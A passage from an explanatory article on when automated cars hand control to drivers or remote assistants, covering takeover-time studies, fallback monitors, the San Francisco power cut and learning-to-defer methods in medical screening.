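| Drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Fastest takeover | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The real road may have made drivers more alert, but the two tests differed in other ways. The motorway drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could take over by braking, steering or pushing a lever, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen. The 1.5-second difference between the medians therefore does not measure the effect of the simulator alone.

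Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators have high relative validity, meaning that they show the direction and relative size of an effect even if the absolute times are wrong. They base this partly on a strong correlation between simulator and road times. But they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before calculating it, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The correlation shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, but not that whatever slows a driver down in a simulator also does so on the road.

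Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis took place in real cars. Simulator experiments can show that using a phone delays a takeover, but drivers may feel less urgency because a crash can't hurt anyone. The experiments also rarely last longer than an afternoon, so they can't show how drivers would respond after a year of commuting without a takeover request.

### How much warning is enough?

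The time budget is the lead time a takeover request gives the driver if the car continues at its current speed. It has to cover the takeover time and the manoeuvre that follows. In the earlier braking example, a car at 108 km/h needs 75 metres to stop, which is the distance it covers in 2.5 seconds at that speed. The table shows some of the measured takeover times with these 2.5 seconds added. The totals apply if the driver's first input is hard braking and the car does not slow down by itself.

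| Takeover time | Source | Time budget needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Zhang and colleagues, overall mean | 5.2 s | 157 m |
| 3.98 s | Level 3 study, mean | 6.5 s | 194 m |
| 15.41 s | Motorway, slowest | 17.9 s | 537 m |
| 16.30 s | Level 3 study, slowest | 18.8 s | 564 m |

A seven-second time budget, which is common in research, would be enough for the two averages but not for the slowest drivers. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and some found that drivers still understood the traffic poorly after seven. Schwarz, summarising earlier research, reports that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a high level of automation and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

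More warning is not always better. If the request comes long before any visible reason for it, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In the reviewed studies, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so the system would have to recognise the problem from that distance. An adaptive time budget is still limited by how early the sensors detect a hazard. If the hazard is four seconds away and the driver needs ten, knowing this helps only if the car can also slow down.

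Some cars have given far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The takeover requests came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in the meta-analysis.

### Takeovers on real roads

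Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. It then selected 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car, which excluded planned actions such as turning. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started braking or steering before the system switched off.

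They measured danger by the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 4 seconds. In 2,031 cases, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off.

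These figures show that the danger often peaks after the handover, so Wang and Zhou suggest that the car keep checking for a possible collision while the driver's braking takes effect. The figures do not prove that the takeovers made driving more dangerous, because when a gap is closing, the time to collision keeps falling until the driver or the system brakes hard enough.

The drivers seem to have reacted to the car's behaviour. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than a model of human braking predicted. However, the recordings came from people who use openpilot, an open-source driving system, either to control the car or to record its factory system. These drivers may be more interested in automation, and more attentive to it, than the average driver.

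### When no request comes

A silent failure is an error that the system makes without warning the driver, and any error the monitor misses can become one. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. Distracted drivers were slower to respond when lane keeping failed silently, and they left their lane more often.

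Wang and colleagues then tested whether a display could help. They put 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a simulator of a Level 2 car. Each driver experienced six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or a construction site in the lane. Half of the drivers drove by day and half by night. Within each half, the drivers were split evenly between four versions of a display projected onto the view of the road:

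- no additional information
- coloured boxes around the objects that the system had detected
- a green line showing the path that the system planned to take
- both the boxes and the line

During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both. The display therefore showed signs of the failure, but it did not sound an alarm.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis, or 85%, but a takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the test did not show whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. On average, drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time and needs about 16 metres to stop with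 the braking assumed above.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. They did affect how well drivers felt they understood the situation and how much they trusted the system. The table shows the significant differences from driving without a display. Individual scores ranged from 2.3 to 7 for understanding and from 0 to 91 for trust.

| Display | Understanding | Trust |
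|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 |

Drivers who rated their understanding higher were more likely to take over, and a statistical model suggested that all three displays helped indirectly by improving understanding. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect, because drivers gave their ratings after each event, and having just reacted in time may have led them to rate their understanding higher. Drivers also reported lower understanding when shown both kinds of information than when shown the boxes alone, possibly because the view became too cluttered.

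Showing drivers the planned path could be a problem, because it made them trust a system that was about to fail without making them significantly more likely to step in.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected takeovers more than the displays did. Drivers took over less often at night and about 0.6 seconds later. They also took over about a second later when a hazard was hidden at first than when it was visible. Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that drivers understood the situation better at night because they were more vigilant, but their results show slightly lower understanding then.

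These drivers had also practised with a silent failure and then experienced six more in one drive. An owner whose car has worked perfectly for months would be less prepared. The experiment covers only Level 2. At Level 3, a driver who is reading would probably not see the display.

### Why better automation makes a worse rescuer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the human to watch the automation and step in when it fails. People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong. Their skills also fade without practice, although the situations the automation can't handle tend to be unusual and to demand more skill than normal operation.

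Both effects become stronger as the automation becomes more reliable. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year with automation gets to practise taking over 15 times a year if the car needs help every 1,000 km, but only about once in seven years if it needs help every 100,000 km.

Better automation can still reduce crashes, even if it gives drivers less practice at taking over. Suppose a practised driver fails in 1% of takeovers and an unpractised one in 20%. Over a million kilometres, the practised driver's car needs 1,000 takeovers, of which 10 fail, and the unpractised driver's car needs 10, of which 2 fail. The second car is safer, but by a factor of 5 instead of 100. An engineer who assumed a 1% failure rate for both drivers would expect the second car to have 0.1 failed takeovers per million kilometres, 20 times too few. A monitor's threshold would be wrong for the same reason if the engineer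 based it on a driver's performance in an experiment.

This mistake is likely in experiments because the drivers get so much practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the second takeover is about a second faster than the first, and most of the studies in their meta-analysis tested the same people repeatedly. Eriksson and colleagues asked drivers to take over or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds. Professional test drivers are an even more favourable case because their job is to watch the car. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google figure of 0.84 seconds on average over 272 automation failures on public roads. But the Uber crash in Tempe shows that a paid operator can stop watching too.

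### Keeping the driver ready

**Driver monitoring.** A camera inside the car can track the driver's eyes and head, and sensors can detect hands on the wheel. Liang and colleagues consider visual attention and physical readiness the best-tested signals for predicting takeover time. Signals such as heart rate are less reliable. The car could use the prediction to warn a distracted driver earlier. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. Monitoring can detect a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but it would not have detected the problem in Victor and colleagues' experiment, where the drivers looked at the obstacle and still crashed.

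A car can warn the driver that a takeover may be needed before it requests one. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, drivers took over faster when the two warnings were 5 or 7 seconds apart than when they were 3 or 9. The interval made no significant difference for drivers who scored high on neuroticism, so one setting may not suit everyone.

The car can also return control in stages. Autonomous Vehicle International describes an experiment in which 30 drivers travelling at 100 km/h had to change lanes to avoid a stopped vehicle. Some got full control at once, while others still felt steering support through the wheel. Drivers with support swerved less and kept a greater distance from the vehicle ahead, but they did not react faster. Gradual handover improves the last step of a takeover, which reaction times do not measure.

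The car can continuously display how well it is handling the conditions, instead of waiting until its uncertainty crosses a threshold. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) reports a test of such a display with 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when necessary and trusted the system less. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the display to know when to look up.

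That reliance is reasonable only if the uncertainty estimate is good. A display based on the network's confidence would show no problem when the network is confidently wrong. A driver who has learned to look up only when the display changes would then be worse off than one without a display. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence out of their display to avoid overloading drivers, so their experiment does not show whether including it would help in a silent failure.

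### What the rules assume

UN Regulation 157 sets the technical requirements for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. When the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, it must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand unless there is a severe failure.

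Ten seconds is well above most of the average takeover times, but not above the slowest ones measured. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the driver will have 10 seconds before a hazard. The system has to keep driving safely during this period, so the rule works only if the automation is still able to do that. It doesn't protect against a silent failure, because the 10 seconds never start.

The regulation distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. While the system is on, it must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movements. After a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of gaze, though it cannot confirm that the driver has understood what is on the road.

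German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from traffic in such cars since 2017. They must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. The system must leave them enough time, but the law does not specify how many seconds. The second duty matters for silent failures, because a driver who keeps reading while the car drifts out of its lane and others sound their horns could be at fault even without a request. After a crash, the driver is liable for damages unless they can show they were not at fault.

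Few cars have given drivers this freedom. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with a system for the 7 Series in 2024. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Tesla's FSD is far more common, but it is a Level 2 system, so its drivers do not have this freedom.

Great Britain plans to give drivers stronger protection under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government intends to implement fully in the second half of 2027. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They must still be fit to drive and must respond to a transition demand, which has to give them enough time to prepare. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed runs out. If a car allowed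 10 seconds and a driver needed 16, the driver would be legally responsible for the car's driving during the last six seconds, before they had taken control.

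## What happens when nobody takes over?

If nobody responds to a takeover request in time, the car has to handle the problem itself. A driverless taxi has to do so from the start, although it can request advice from a remote employee. Every fallback relies on some part of the system that still works, and the most obvious one, stopping, can itself cause a crash.

### The options

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
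|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Steering and a view of the lane | Faster traffic from behind |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Correct information about obstacles | It may get the same wrong information |
| Rely on another sensor | A sensor that the problem has not affected | Less detail about the scene |
| Pull over | A view of the neighbouring lanes and a free place to stop | A collision while changing lanes |
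| Stop in the lane | The brakes | A collision from behind |

The best choice depends on what has failed. If glare has blinded the camera but the lidar still works, the car may be able to reach the next exit at reduced speed. If the car can no longer detect whether the lane beside it is free, pulling over could be more dangerous than stopping. A car can also combine fallbacks, for example by slowing down at the first sign of trouble and looking for a place to stop only if the trouble persists.

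### Backup controllers

Backup controllers usually follow the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses as a baseline. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. A simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the car is about to violate a safety condition, such as a minimum distance to obstacles or to the edge of the road. In Tsai and Hariri's own system, the backup keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

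The backup has to take control while it can still prevent the crash. In the earlier braking example, a backup that took control 60 metres from the stationary vehicle would still hit it at 48 km/h, even if the controller worked perfectly.

Verification also covers only how the controller reacts to the information it receives. If the detector has missed a pedestrian and the backup uses the same list of objects, the backup will drive on too. The backup protects against bad steering decisions, but it can protect against missed objects only if it has its own source of information.

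A backup also responds only to dangers its engineers designed it to check for. Tsai and Hariri simulated motorway drives in which faulty commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its travel budget. The car completed 44% of the drives both without a backup and with a Simplex backup, which checked for collisions but not route violations. A monitor that predicted whether the car could still complete the route raised the share to 73%. Tsai and Hariri inserted the faults themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are.

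### Choosing a fallback: the Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system whose fallback depends on which of two monitors raises an alarm.

The **function monitor** compares several neural networks that detect objects independently, for example one using a camera and one using lidar. It works as follows:

1. It calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores all objects outside it.
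2. It compares the class, distance and size that the networks report for each object inside the zone.
3. If the differences exceed limits from a hazard analysis, it raises an alarm. A voting component then excludes the network that disagrees with the majority, and the car drives on using the others.

The **anomaly monitor** uses an autoencoder or a similar network to check whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the image does not, all of the detection networks may be unreliable and outvoting one of them would not help, so the car switches to a detector that uses fixed rules. It groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This gives a cruder picture but does not depend on training examples. The car can then continue under restrictions or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

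If the car cannot resolve the problem, it alerts a remote control centre. An operator there can look at the camera and lidar data, change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the Volkswagen's path. The camera network labelled the box a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the Volkswagen made an emergency stop.

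To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the road. The training data had not included anyone in that position, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car again made an emergency stop. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the system with the recordings from this test, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

Both monitors worked in these two scenes, but the tests give no detection or false-alarm rates. Both alarms also led to the most drastic response. The car had only two detection networks, so neither could be outvoted. Aslam and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the switch to the rule-based detector, so the choice between milder fallbacks exists only as a design. The rule-based detector could also have trouble with the second scene, because a person lying on the ground does not look like an upright cylinder. To avoid missing that person,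 it would have to treat every cluster in the car's path as an obstacle, whatever its shape.

Retraining removed the alarm for a scene that the system had just learned. That is useful, but it does not show that the system would recognise a different person in a different position. Without the alarm, the car no longer stops automatically, so the ordinary driving software has to avoid the person.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

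An emergency stop in a parking lot puts hardly anyone at risk, but on a motorway the drivers behind have to react to it. Suppose a driver is approaching at 108 km/h, takes two seconds to react and then brakes as in the earlier examples. The table shows how large the gap has to be to avoid a collision.

| Speed of the car ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 28 m |
| 54 km/h | 49 m |
| Stationary | 135 m |

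A car that halves its speed is much easier to avoid than one that stops. The figures also assume that the driver behind realises immediately how slow the car ahead is, which is hard at night. A heavy truck usually needs more distance to brake. If the automation can still detect the road, continuing slowly to an exit or a hard shoulder is therefore usually better than stopping in the lane. If it can't, driving on is also risky.

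In September 2026, technology websites reported on two fatal US crashes involving stationary Teslas. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), both cars were 2020 Model 3s that had stopped in a live lane, and both of their drivers died after another vehicle hit them from behind. One crash happened on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm on 6 October 2025, when a truck pushed the Tesla into a second truck. The other happened on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 am on 31 October 2025, when a large pickup hit the Tesla.

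The reports are based on Electrek's matching of the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. For both crashes, Tesla listed the car's speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* notes that Tesla redacts the same details in 99.9% of its crash reports, so the redactions don't suggest that these two cases are unusual.

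The public records do not show why either car stopped. For the Florida crash, Electrek suggests phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, or a medical emergency while the system was holding the car in place. The system could also have stopped the car because the driver had not responded to warnings. Only this last explanation would make the stop a fallback, and there is no public evidence for it. The two crashes show how dangerous a stationary car on a motorway is, but the available evidence does not establish that either was a failed fallback.

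### What a remote assistant decides

Driverless taxis can also ask a remote human assistant for help. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, explains its version in *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car that is unsure sends a specific question, such as whether it can proceed through an intersection where the traffic lights are out. The driving software can then follow the assistant's advice or reject it.

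The software keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout, with exceptions for cars that have already stopped. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on questions to seven US operators.

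In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

How often the cars ask for help is unknown, because all seven operators refused to tell the senator's office. Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit. Its cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took one minute, 70 assistants could answer at most 4,200 requests an hour, or about one for every six miles of driving. The true rate must normally be lower, or a queue would build up, but it could be slightly lower or a hundred times lower.

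The operators were somewhat more open about delays in the connection. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility, another operator, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Such delays matter for remote driving, but hardly at all for a stationary car waiting for advice. How long that car waits depends mainly on how soon an assistant is free and how long they need to understand the scene, and the published delays include neither.

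Several operators' cars are designed to reach a safe state on their own if the connection fails, typically by pulling off the road. The senator's office points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe state without the advice it had requested.

All seven operators also said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Remote assistance therefore also needs safeguards against human error, because a car that requests help when its software is uncertain has little basis for rejecting the answer.

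### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited at intersections for an answer.

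Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for such taxi services, that the first traffic lights failed at about noon but caused its cars little trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

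*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which ended new rides but did not remove the cars that were already stuck.

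These figures come from Waymo and the city, not from a regulator's finding, and the two accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. SFMTA also accepts that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and requested help when uncertain, as their designers intended, but this fallback works only if someone responds soon.

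### Why the queue grew so quickly

An invented fleet of 100 taxis with four remote assistants shows how this can happen. On a normal day, each taxi asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes about a minute. The assistants could answer 240 requests an hour but receive only 100, so they seem to have plenty of spare time. If requests arrive independently, about one in ten waits, and the average wait across all requests is 3 seconds.

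Now suppose the same 100 requests all arrive at once. The assistants answer four a minute, so the last taxis wait 24 minutes, even though the total number of requests in that hour has not changed.

A power cut is worse because the requests keep coming. Suppose each taxi needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The assistants can help four taxis a minute, so each of the 100 taxis gets a turn only every 25 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, 1 being helped and 14 waiting. At any moment, 56 of the 100 taxis are stopped in the road waiting for help.

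| Requests | Average wait with four assistants |
|---|---|
| One per taxi per hour, independent | 3 seconds |
| One per taxi, all at the same moment | 12 minutes |
| One after every 10 minutes of driving | 14 minutes |
| One after every 50 minutes of driving | 5 seconds |

If the taxis requested help after every 10 minutes of driving, the fleet would need at least ten assistants to keep up, and more to keep the waits short. Alternatively, the taxis could be made to request help less often, as in the last row.

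Waymo has chosen this second approach. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and is now adapting them to its larger fleet.

This change fits Chow's rule. A request does more harm when the queue is long, because the car blocks the road while it waits, so the confidence level below which the car asks for help should be lower in a power cut than on a normal day. But with fewer requests, assistants have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often assistants used to tell a car *not* to proceed, and Waymo's accounts of the power cut do not include that number.

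Once cars are stuck, answering requests faster may not be enough. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some of the taxis were blocking each other. An assistant may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in autonomous vehicles, similarly called for additional permit requirements above a certain fleet size (Roy, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both sides agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

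More assistants would not help if the cars could not reach them. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a major earthquake could do the same over a wider area. Hundreds of cars would then have to make way for emergency vehicles without advice.

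## Does the same scheme work in medicine and for language models?

A radiologist who receives a doubtful scan usually has minutes or hours to examine it, and the patient is in no immediate danger in the meantime, so medicine doesn't have the car's lead-time problem. Large studies of breast screening show that a network and doctors can divide the work well. The problem is different for a language model, which can write "I don't know" but gets no credit for it on most tests.

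### Passing on the right cases

The monitors described so far hand over the cases in which the network is least reliable. This is a mistake if the human is even less reliable in those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system learns to hand over a case when the human is more likely to be right. The paper describes a network that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is worse at detecting them, the network should answer despite its low confidence.

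In an invented example, 100 patients may have such a melanoma and 100 have a common rash. The network correctly diagnoses 60 of the first group and 90 of the second, while the doctor correctly diagnoses 50 and 98.

| Who decides | Errors, melanoma group | Errors, rash group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network decides everything | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doctor decides everything | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Doctor gets the network's least certain cases (melanoma) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
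| Doctor gets the cases they are better at (rash) | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Handing over the least certain cases gives the worst result of the four, even though the network's confidence is perfectly accurate.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever

probability of the most likely class ≤ probability that the doctor is right

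with both probabilities depending on the image. Madras and colleagues show that ordinary abstention, with its fixed cost for a handover, is the special case in which the human does equally well on every input.

The system has to learn both probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the list of classes and train the network on images for which they know both the correct class and the doctor's decision. The loss for one image is

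loss = −ln(share of the correct class) − m × ln(share of "defer")

where m is 1 if the doctor was right about this image and 0 if not. Images that the doctor gets right therefore push the "defer" share up. If d is the probability that the doctor is right, ideal training gives "defer" a share of d/(1 + d) and divides each class probability by 1 + d. In the example, the best class gets 40% and "defer" 33% for a melanoma patient, so the network answers. For a rash patient the shares are 45% and 49%, so it defers.

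A simpler method trains the network first, then trains a second model to predict the doctor's accuracy, and compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can fail when the network is too simple to learn everything. The network is trained to fit all patients and may end up poor on all of them, including a large group that the doctor already judges perfectly. Training both parts together can instead fit the network to the patients whom the doctor finds hard. But such a network depends on the doctor it was trained with, and might do badly if used alone.

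Learning to defer can also hand too many cases to humans. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds an estimate of the network's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, this version deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). Hospitals employ more than one doctor, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with deferral to several experts.

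### Simulations based on past decisions

Hospitals often cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, therefore developed CoDoC, which needs only the software's score for each image:

1. Engineers collect past cases with the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
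2. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the software and the clinician were right. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, because cancers are rare and the raw numbers jump around.
3. It finds the range of scores in which the clinicians did better and passes on new cases that fall into it.

The table shows results for breast screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

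| Test data | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 25,856 women | Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| UK | Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK | CoDoC, deferring to the two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| US, 7,074 examinations | One reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| US | Software alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| US | CoDoC, deferring to the reader | 96.7% | 90.9% |

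The UK and US sensitivities are not comparable, because the UK figures count cancers found up to 39 months later and the US figures only those found up to 120 days later. In the UK data, CoDoC would have reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7 and callbacks from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. The US test included only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means one was missed.

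The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not improve results for the two best. The team then let CoDoC learn from the test answers, which gives an upper limit on what any rule using only these scores could achieve. That limit was hardly better than the software alone. Deferral can only help if the scores can be used to identify a group of cases in which the doctor does better.

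Breast screening can also use plain abstention. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) sets two thresholds. The network declares an examination normal if its score is below the lower threshold and suspicious if it is above the upper one, and a radiologist decides the rest. On data from two screening sites that the network had not seen in training, the network alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2%. The combination reached a sensitivity of 89.8%, raised specificity from 93.4% to 94.3%, and correctly cleared 63% of examinations automatically. So a network that is worse than the doctor overall can still improve the result if it is better on the cases it decides.

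Both studies combined the software's outputs with decisions that doctors had made years earlier without it. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result, right or wrong. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians would judge a deferred case as they had originally, but a doctor who knows that the software deferred a case may look at it differently. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings for CoDoC "hypothetical".

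### What radiologists did with the alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The radiologists used a later version of Leibig and colleagues' software, which marked some examinations as normal in advance. Its "safety net" alert appeared only when a radiologist had called a highly suspicious examination normal. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

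| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Seeing the software's assessment therefore changed the radiologist's judgement in 48% of cases, well below the 100% assumed in the simulation. The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the group with software support, although a second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have been correct, but only later diagnoses could show this.

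Radiologists also overruled the "normal" mark, sending 8,032 of the 154,891 marked examinations to a joint review, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. They spent a median of 16 seconds on marked examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a mark nor an alert. Easy images take less time, but the mark could also have made radiologists less careful. Eisemann and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they could not measure reading times without the software.

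With software support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and the group with support contained more examinations that the software classified as normal. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with support and 6.0 without it, and radiologists with support called back more women (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4).

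The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to screening with or without software support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Lund University, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the software also marked suspicious spots in the images.

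| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

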